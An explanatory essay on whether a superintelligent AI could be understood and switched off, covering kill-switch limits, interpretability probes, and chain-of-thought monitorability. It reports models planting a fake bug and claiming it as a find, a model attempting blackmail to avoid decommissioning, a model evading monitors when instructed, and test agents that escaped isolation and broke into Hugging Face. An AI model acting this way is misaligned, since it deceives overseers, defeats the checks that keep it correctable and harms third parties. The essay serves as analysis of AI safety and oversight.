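# Could people understand and switch off a superintelligent AI that society depended on?

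## What it takes to switch off an AI system

An off switch, or kill switch, for artificial intelligence (AI) is any means of halting an AI system, such as cutting the power to its computers, deleting its files or revoking the passwords it uses. It is rarely a single device. Companies routinely retire AI models, usually without much trouble. It is harder to know whether people could stop a far more capable system that an economy and much of daily life relied on. They would need to see in time that they had to stop it, succeed in doing so, and be able to live with the result.

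A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. None exists today, so evidence from present systems bears on the question only indirectly. What people learn now about who owns the servers, who holds copies of a model and whether a hospital still has paper procedures should carry over fairly well, because these things have little to do with how capable the AI is. Evidence about whether a system would work against people trying to halt it carries over less well, because that depends on abilities that present models have only in part. A model that accepts shutdown in a laboratory test is weak evidence about one that could out-plan the testers. Difficulty stopping a weak system is more informative because it gives people some reason to expect worse from a strong one, though engineers may also repair whatever failed.

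### The question from Butler to Bostrom

The worry about depending on machines is older than the electronic computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the narrator translates a treatise called "The Book of the Machines", whose fictional author wants his countrymen to destroy their machinery before it masters them. He cannot ask them to destroy all of it, because people who lost every machine would be "extinct in six weeks". He asks them instead to destroy whatever they can spare, and soon, because the suffering will be great now but greater later. He expects no open conflict with the machines. In Butler's account, most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money, and the change will be too gradual for human wishes and the machines' ever to clash. Although the book is a satire, its point about timing still holds. If reliance grows every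 year, stopping does the least harm early on, when few people see a reason to stop.

Alan Turing briefly mentioned the off switch in *Can digital computers think?*, a 1951 talk on BBC radio. His concern was human pride. He assumed for the sake of argument that people could keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought the species ought to feel humbled even so. In another broadcast that year, he went further and said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel. Historians disagree about how much he was joking.

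Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a working switch could still be useless. His argument doesn't require society to depend on the machine or the machine to be hostile. He allowed that people might come to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but that understanding may arrive long after the machine has finished its work. The checkers programs of his day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he thought this sort of automation left designers without a real grasp of how the machine reached its conclusions.

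In Wiener's terms, stopping a machine is a feedback action, because a person needs information about what is happening before they have a reason to act. Good brakes don't help a driver who sees the wall too late. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because he gets no information about their position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory is not especially fast or clever, as long as the owner finds out too late.

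The dependence argument returned in its bluntest form in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted a passage that had troubled him in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He had discovered only on turning the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski supposed that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without deliberately handing over power or having machines seize it. Society would meanwhile grow more complex, until nobody could intelligently make the decisions that kept it running. At that stage turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

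The last step of this argument is weak. People who no longer make a decision still have something to return to if someone has maintained a fallback, meaning a person, procedure or simpler system that can take over when the AI stops. Fallbacks cost money and unpractised skills fade, so the drift that Kaczynski described is plausible, but budgets and training can slow it. He also described an alternative in which humans keep control of the large systems, but a tiny elite holds all of that control. An off switch exists in that case too, but most people have no say in its use.

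The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared switching off an AI to switching off the internet, the comparison people now repeat most often. When an interviewer asked why humans could not simply pull the plug on machines that had become too powerful, Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, answered that even systems with no will and no ability to plan can be hard to switch off, and asked where the off switch to the entire internet was. He used the same question to illustrate dependence in a 2015 TED talk, available in full as Amara's transcript *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He then gave a second reason to doubt that people could switch off a superintelligent AI. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had grounds to switch off humanity and never did, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent agent would do that much better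 than humans can.

Comparing AI to the internet raises two separate difficulties. The internet has no off switch because many organisations own its parts, and people would hesitate to use one because so much else would stop. The comparison shows that either difficulty can arise even if no machine has goals of its own. It fits AI as a whole much better than it fits a single AI model, which one company may run on computers it can list.

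One objection to the chimpanzee comparison is that chimpanzees never built humans and could never switch them off. Bostrom anticipated this in the interview, asking whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance if every human had a small off switch at the back of the neck. They probably would not. But he was assuming an agent that already roamed freely and did not want people to switch it off. Why a machine with a goal would come to resist shutdown needs a separate argument, which computer scientists have since formalized. Bostrom's conclusion was milder than some of the coverage. IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reported that the first AI to surpass human capabilities would be "impossible to switch off". In the talk, he said that shutting it off is "not necessarily so easy", and that people should not be confident they have the matter under control.

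### Where a model runs

How easy it is to switch off an AI system depends a good deal on where the system physically is. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, is stored as files that contain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough hardware can run it. To run the model, a developer loads the weights into the memory of a group of linked chips, which then answers requests. One group can serve only a limited number of people at once, so the developer loads the same weights onto many groups, often in several data centres. Some of these data centres belong to cloud companies, which rent out computing power and may also sell access to the model to their own customers.

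The strongest AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug, although companies can turn off individual machines, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explained in September 2026. Software sends each user's request to a copy of the model that has room for it, and redirects traffic if a server breaks down. Engineers design services this way so that faults do not interrupt them, but it also means that unplugging one server does not stop the model.

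Agents spread the system across more machines. An agent is a model given tools and permission to carry out a series of actions by itself. The model runs in a data centre and produces an instruction, such as to open a file. An ordinary program on a customer's laptop or a company's server carries out the instruction and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next instruction. Cutting the connection ends this loop, but it does not undo what the agent has already done, and a program the agent installed on somebody else's machine may keep running.

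Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, said in *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an AFP explainer published by NDTV, that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it the computing power it needs. But if somebody had used AI to spread a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, responders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, device by device.

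### What each kind of stop halts

"Switching off the AI" can therefore mean anything from ending one task to finding every copy of every model in the world.

| What people stop | Who can do it | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One request or session | The operator | The agent's other sessions |
| One agent | The operator, by revoking its credentials | Other agents on the same model, and any programs already started elsewhere |
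| One customer's account | The customer or the provider | Every other customer's use |
| One model | The developer, with its cloud partners | The developer's other models; the stored weights, from which the model can restart |
| One company's whole service | The company, or the hosts it rents from | Other companies' models, and any copies of weights outside the company's control |
| All copies everywhere | Nobody alone | Nothing, if every holder complied |

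Commercial tools can already perform shutdowns of limited scope. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a request, a session, an agent or an entire company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The company, which has an interest in selling the product, told Axios that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

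No comparable tool exists for switching off all AI. Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at the French research centre CNRS, told AFP that the image of a single button is misleading, because a huge number of companies run many kinds of software and no one person controls all of it. Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales, in comments NDTV also carried, considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and in practice when one operator fully controls a centralised system, but he thinks stopping everything becomes much harder once people have let AI programs act on other software, files and machines.

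Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which makes the last row of the table even harder. Each download is a complete working copy that runs without any connection to the developer. The developer can remove the files from its own website or change the licence for future users, but it cannot remotely delete the copies on other people's disks, and it usually has no list of who has them. Holders can rename the files, modify them, pass them on or run them on a computer with no internet connection. The same would be true of stolen weights.

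Nobody can recall published weights, but an authority may still be able to stop a particular copy from running. A large model needs a lot of expensive hardware, which the authority could shut down if it found it. Small models run on ordinary laptops, and searching for those is almost hopeless.

### Four conditions for a successful stop

For any of these stops to work, people must recognise that they should stop the system, they must be able to reach it, the system must not prevent the stop, and people must be able to cope without it. Any of these conditions can fail even with ordinary machines.

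Recognition fails when a family doesn't know that their gas boiler is leaking carbon monoxide. They can reach the switch and could manage a night without heating, but they don't turn the boiler off because the gas has no smell. People can look for warning signs in an AI system's actions, in its chain of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer or action), or in its internal state (the numbers a model computes while it works). Interpretability research tries to explain behaviour from those numbers. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given behaviour from the chain of thought and the actions.

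Current monitoring misses a good deal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its automated monitors on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. According to company figures reported by Axios, the monitors caught only eight of the attacks every time and did not catch half of them in any trial. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a rule that is meant to favour stopping when staff are uncertain. When its monitor raises an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule would have helped Wiener's factory owner only if something had raised an alert.

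For an AI system, reach means locating every copy that matters and having the technical means and the legal authority to halt it. The owner of a model aeroplane loses reach when it flies out of radio range. He can see that it is heading for the trees, the engine would respond to his signal, and he can afford another aeroplane, but the signal doesn't arrive.

Compliance, the requirement that the system not prevent the stop, can fail even in a machine without a mind. A worn diesel engine can begin to burn its own lubricating oil. When the driver turns the key to cut off the fuel, the engine keeps running on the oil and may speed up until it destroys itself. To stop it, a mechanic has to block the air intake. An AI system might similarly defeat a stop because software restarts it automatically, or it might do so because continuing serves its goal. Researchers call the property of accepting correction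 or shutdown, without resisting or manipulating the people who order it, corrigibility.

How much harm it does to stop a system depends on what can take its place. A pilot with an engine fire in a twin-engine aircraft shuts that engine down and lands on the other one, but a pilot with a single engine, who can shut it down just as easily, may hesitate because nothing else will keep the aircraft up. People depend on a system in this sense when stopping it would cause serious harm because no adequate substitute is ready. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, told AFP that growing dependence is the more concrete danger of AI, and that talk of kill switches can distract from it by suggesting a machine with a will of its own.

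The stop fails if any one of the four conditions is missing. Moderate confidence in each condition therefore justifies less confidence that the stop will work. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all four would hold only about 66 percent of the time. A failed stop may lead to what researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and control is costly or impossible to regain.

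In practice, these conditions probably affect one another. People who badly need a system have a motive to read an ambiguous warning as a false alarm, so dependence can make them less likely to recognize a danger as well as making a shutdown more disruptive. A shutdown narrow enough to spare bystanders may also miss copies of the system, and widening it to catch more copies halts more of the work that people rely on. Papernot told AFP, in the NDTV explainer, that he expects computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch as institutions and businesses build AI into what they do, because every legitimate function running on that power would stop as well.

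## Reading a model's internal state: GPT-6 Astra and Claude

Warning signs in an AI system's actions may come too late, so developers also try to read what leads up to those actions. They can examine the model's internal state, which is a complete record in a form nobody fully understands. They can also read its chain of thought, which is in more or less ordinary language but may leave out important information.

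### Activations, features and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which updates the list by doing arithmetic on it. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and chooses the next token from those with high scores. Anyone who has the weights can record all these numbers. Working out what the numbers mean is difficult because training set the weights and no engineer assigned meanings to the numbers.

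A single number in an activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so researchers get better results by studying directions, which are particular combinations of many numbers. When a direction corresponds to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a line's length in characters, they call it a feature. Researchers can find features without deciding in advance what to look for by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They then have to work out what each entry stands for, usually by studying the texts that trigger it most strongly.

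A probe takes fewer resources, but it finds only what its builder is looking for. Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and researchers wanted to detect deception. They collect honest answers, whose activations average (1, 3), and deceptive answers, whose activations average (4, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, −1), so the probe multiplies the first number by three and subtracts the second. Honest answers score 0 on average and deceptive ones score 10, so the researchers set the alarm at 5. A new answer with the activation (3, 1) scores 8 and raises the alarm, while one with (2, 4) scores 2 and doesn't.

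Real examples vary around their averages, so some fall on the wrong side of the line. These errors matter a great deal if deception is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 tasks involve deception, and a probe catches 95 percent of the deceptive tasks but wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 95 deceptive tasks and 999 honest ones. The researchers could raise the alarm threshold so that the probe wrongly flags only 1 honest task in 10,000, or about 10 in total, but catches just 60 of the 100 deceptive ones.

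| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive tasks caught | 95 | 60 |
| Deceptive tasks missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 999 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 86% |

With the low threshold, about ten in eleven alarms are false, and staff may stop taking them seriously. The high threshold makes alarms trustworthy, but staff then miss two in every five deceptions. Base rates this low are realistic. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with its newest model, its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of them, or 0.06 percent.

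The invented error rates are also optimistic, because they assume that the examples used to build the probe resemble the deception it will be used to detect. A probe built from examples of models lying on instruction may respond to fiction about liars, and may miss a model that misleads people for its own reasons. Nobody has a large collection of verified examples of models doing the latter.

A probe can also pick up information that is present in the activation but doesn't affect what the model does. To check whether a feature matters, researchers add it to the activation, remove it or swap it for another, then run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes as expected. If the model still deceives after they remove a supposed "deception" feature, that feature was at most a by-product of the deception.

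### A workspace inside Claude

The most extensive recent work of this kind comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a Claude model could put into words, whether or not it does. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs unnoticed. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

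Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation at one layer changes the activations at the final layer, for the current token and later ones. This effect is the matrix of derivatives ∂h′/∂h, where h is the activation at the chosen layer and h′ is the activation at the final layer. On a single prompt, the matrix mixes what the activation generally disposes the model to say with its effect in that particular context. The researchers therefore averaged the matrix over 1,000 prompts to get one fixed matrix, J, for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's ordinary output step, which produces a ranked list of words.

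For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped only the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, the same kind of swap redirected the answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

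About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, and together they explain less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Yet multi-step reasoning seems to depend mostly on that small part. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each unspoken intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens detects and the remainder. Swapping the detected part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they held the detected part fixed.

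Other tasks hardly use the workspace. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Evidently the model also held the information about the language in another form, which it used for routine work.

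The audits are the most relevant part for someone deciding whether to halt a system. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug it had been asked to find, and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed the word "fake" before the model wrote any word suggesting deception. The audits also covered a model that other researchers had trained to please a flawed grading system and to conceal that aim. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of that model's answers, even to neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

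This is progress, though the researchers already knew what aim the model had and which words to count. An auditor who didn't know what the model was hiding might well overlook "reward" in a long list of other words. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has published an explainer, *J-Space*, that reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method there. They cannot try it on Claude unless Anthropic gives them access to its internal state.

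Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits of the lens. It can show only concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads) appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "user", "deceive" and "attacker" could mean that the model is planning to deceive its user or that it has noticed an attacker trying to. Some readouts make no sense. The researchers also cannot predict which tasks will pass through the workspace, and they warn that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass it, as the fluent Spanish did. Because of these limits, a readout that shows no sign of misbehaviour is weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

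### The chain of thought and GPT-6 Astra

The chain of thought is much easier to read. A second model can check it for signs of trouble as it appears, across millions of sessions, and a person can review the passages it flags. But the chain of thought can be an incomplete or misleading account of how the first model reached its answer.

There is still good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative on hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argued that a model working on a long problem has to write down intermediate results because it can do only so much computation before producing each token. The text then serves as working memory, and someone who reads it sees part of the reasoning. The Claude experiments fit this account.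 When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the model's internal workspace, its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it solved them in writing than when it answered directly.

Korbak and colleagues called this a fragile opportunity. Further training could make the text less legible if developers reward only correct answers. If developers reward text that looks harmless, models could learn to write harmless-looking text whatever they go on to do. New designs might reason entirely in activations, without writing any of their reasoning down. The authors asked developers to measure monitorability and consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

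OpenAI has since published such measurements, and the results have worsened. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The details are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several of his colleagues had helped write the 2025 paper.

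To measure monitorability, OpenAI has one model perform a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the experimenters slip in a hint and the monitor must judge whether it influenced the answer. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it passes. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but passes no innocent ones, so flagging everything doesn't improve its score. OpenAI repeats the test with the monitor seeing only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or both.

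Monitors that saw only the chain of thought and monitors that saw everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text. Most of the drop came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which were sometimes empty and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed, except in two of the test environments. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, although OpenAI attributes part of that rise to imperfections in the tests.

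Two further results suggest that the decline isn't just a matter of style. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out any reasoning. Sol could solve problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra could solve ones that would take 30.9 minutes. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. If the figure is even roughly right, the argument from working memory now applies to a smaller share of tasks, because a model that can solve half-hour problems without written reasoning has less need to write any.

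The second result is that Astra controls its reasoning text better than two other OpenAI models. OpenAI asked the models to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule about that text, such as using only lowercase letters. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. A model that can shape its reasoning text on request could in principle shape it for other purposes. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the company's monitors sometimes missed what it did, mainly on tasks it could complete with little written reasoning.

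OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it behaves better than Sol. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the chain of thought, which is less informative in Astra, so some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Tests that depend more on what the models do also favour Astra. When warned or refused access at the highest reasoning effort, Astra kept looking for another way to finish the job in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol. Astra probably behaves better overall, but how much better is uncertain.

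If later models show similar declines, the company expects that it will soon be much less confident that its present monitors can detect many forms of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Outsiders depend heavily on such commitments because they often see less than the developer does. AISI found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries OpenAI supplies to users were missing during some long simulated tasks.

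### Models that recognise tests

Developers learn most of what they know about a model's dangerous tendencies by provoking them in artificial situations. If the model can distinguish these situations from real ones, good behaviour in a test may not predict good behaviour elsewhere. A model may also act recklessly because it misclassifies a real environment as artificial.

Recent models often write that they are in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at its second-highest. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo, which had only three days with the model, concluded that because Astra mentioned being tested so often, its low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence of its alignment or misalignment.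 OpenAI also treats results of this kind as unreliable.

More realistic tests help somewhat. In OpenAI's replay of real coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion only catches cases where the model writes down its suspicion.

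The Claude experiments show that suspicion of being tested can also appear in the internal state and that it affects behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the role of an assistant with access to email at a fictional company. The assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission it that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". In 180 ordinary runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and it wrote that the scenario was a test in 71 percent of them. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", the model mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7 percent.

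Recognising the test therefore accounted for some of the good behaviour but not most of it, since the model still refused on ethical grounds in the great majority of the altered runs. The 7 percent is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail a real person, because deleting those directions may disturb more than the model's recognition of a test, and suppressing a model's doubts about an implausible story makes it more credulous than normal. The experiment does show that a model can score zero in a behavioural test and still have a tendency that appears once it stops treating the situation as fiction.

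### Whether reading can certify a more capable system

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for optimism in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argued that training may give models an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power, and that researchers would struggle to establish this from behaviour because they cannot catch a model thinking about it. He hoped for something like a medical scan of a model, and set his company the goal of interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He considers the technology's progress inexorable ("We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it"), and he did not propose using the scan to halt the technology as a whole.

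Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to hopes of this kind a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks the research is worth doing but doubts that it will deliver high reliability. Current tools leave part of every activation unexplained, and failing to find deception does not show that it is absent. A much more capable system might also represent things in ways the tools do not capture, or learn to defeat them. Nanda does not expect behavioural tests alone to do better, and he recommends using interpretability as one imperfect layer of protection among several. Later in 2025, his team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to methods it could judge by their usefulness on concrete safety problems.

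The two disagree mainly about what it would mean if the tools found nothing. People need only one convincing sign of danger to order a stop, so a tool that sometimes provides one is valuable even if it misses a lot. Certifying that a system may safely keep running requires confidence that they would have seen a danger if there were one. The 2026 results on Claude strengthen the case for using the tools to order a stop, but do little to support using them to certify safety, because the researchers do not claim that all strategic or misaligned reasoning passes through the part of the model they can read.

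Certification would be harder still if the AI were far more capable than people. The lens translates activations into single tokens from a vocabulary built for human text. A superintelligence might rely on concepts that no human language has a word for, and the lens would then show the nearest words or none at all. A mild version of the same problem arises when a more capable model writes a shorter chain of thought, since nobody can follow as much of its reasoning in plain language.

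People may not need to understand everything in a model's internal state, though. A security guard who cannot understand a physicist's research can still notice that she is copying the keys. Similarly, a probe or an intervention might reveal whether a system is preparing to switch off its monitor, even if nobody understands its whole plan. Other AI models can help interpret the internal state, as they already help monitor chains of thought, but people then have to decide how far to trust those models. On present evidence, nobody can certify a frontier model by reading its internal state, and it would be unwise to count on doing so for a superintelligence.

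### The argument from the halting problem

Some researchers think certification faces a mathematical barrier as well as a practical one. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2021) considered a plan to contain a superintelligence by checking in advance whether each program it might run would harm people. They argued from the halting problem that no such check can exist in general. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

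Suppose someone had a perfect checker that took any program and its input and always reported correctly whether running it would harm people. For any program T, they could write a new program that first simulates T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if the simulation finishes. The new program would cause harm if T halts, and only then, so checking it would show whether T halts. Since no procedure can do that for every T, the perfect checker cannot exist.

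The proof is sound, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. It has nothing to do with intelligence, because the program it relies on could be a few lines long. It also rules out only a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program, and people would not need to run every program. Engineers have already proved important properties of particular programs, such as seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers designed to be verified. The theorem still allows a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs but would never approve a harmful one.

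Halting is less of a difficulty for present models. A language model performs a bounded number of operations for each token, and an operator can limit the number of tokens and actions in a session, so the session must end. Someone could then, in principle, determine what such a system would do by trying every possible input, but there are far too many inputs to try. Better methods might reduce the computation needed, and they would have to do so only for the restricted systems that people choose to build.

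It is still hard to specify what to prove. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that a precise definition of harm exists. An engineer can prove that a program never writes to a certain file, but nobody knows how to express "does not harm people" in terms of a model's weights. A model's effects also depend on what other people and programs do with its output. No one has come close to such a proof for a frontier model. A system simple enough to verify may also be much less useful than its unverified competitors, which would give companies a reason not to limit themselves to verifiable systems.

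The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from switching a system off, since an operator can cut the power without first working out what the program would have done. But operators have no checker that is always right, so those who halt every system their checker cannot clear will sometimes halt harmless ones.

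## Finding the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion

Readable reasoning protects people only if somebody reads it in time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI controlled the computers the agents ran on, held their weights and recorded their chains of thought. Even so, it did not connect the agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

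The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It relied on isolating each agent from the internet and from the other agents, but the isolation failed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

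Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and investigates incidents, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation. They were unpaid, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with the investigators. The questions covered how the agents behaved, not how OpenAI detected and responded to the intrusion. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on OpenAI for what its staff saw and decided, chiefly on the technical report it published on 26 August, the same day METR published its report.

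### Ten weeks of signals

The table combines dates from OpenAI's report with dates from Hugging Face. The last column gives the number of days until OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

| Date (2026) | What happened | How people responded | Days to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents on a shared server | Nobody notices | 69 |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The activity continues | 55 |
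| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the server | They take it offline, cancel the agents' credentials and rebuild it | 15 |
| 8 July | A day after testing resumes, agents are back on the internet with a new message board | Nobody notices | 12 |
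| 11 July | Agents take the first data from Hugging Face | Hugging Face has not yet pieced its alerts together | 9 |
| 13 July | The attack is still going on | Hugging Face cuts the agents' access | 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data is safe | 4 |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert | Responders begin stopping the tests | 1 |
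| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacts Hugging Face and makes the link | 0 |

The alert on 27 June is a fairer point from which to measure the delay than the first message, which was one agent's note about a missing file. Nobody could have foreseen a break-in from that note, but by 27 June responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using an improvised message board and working their way through the network. The agents first took something from Hugging Face two weeks after the alert. Hugging Face cut them off after 16 days, and OpenAI learned that they were its own after 23. Counting from the first message would make those last two delays 62 and 69 days.

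The accounts differ on some dates. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's first call to Hugging Face under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI's report gives 17 July. A later timeline from Hugging Face, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, starts earlier than OpenAI's because it includes the time the agents spent on a third party's computer, which they used as a base. It puts the first recovered action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face itself from 11 July.

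The Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. That is right counting from the end of the intrusion, but the delay was nine days counting from the first theft of data.

### Who stopped the agents

The attack was weakening before Hugging Face ended it. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, and by that morning all the main coordinators of the attack were gone. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The runs may have reached a limit on time or computing power. OpenAI is unlikely to have ended them because of the attack, which it did not yet know about. The agents had also found little at Hugging Face that helped them with their tests, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue.

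Some agents continued anyway, and in the first hour of 13 July they were downloading Hugging Face's source code. Later that day, Hugging Face's security team cut their network access. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the small technology firm noze, reports that the last action Hugging Face recovered came after the cut, at 14:14 UTC. METR's transcripts also show the agents losing access at about this time. So Hugging Face ended the intrusion, though the runs that had expired a day earlier probably made this easier. It is impossible to say whether the attack would have stopped by itself.

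Hugging Face had been slow too. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. But several of the company's tools had produced warnings during the attack, and nobody had put them together in time. Most of the break-in happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". Even a one-night delay can do serious harm, because the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator control over several groups of machines.

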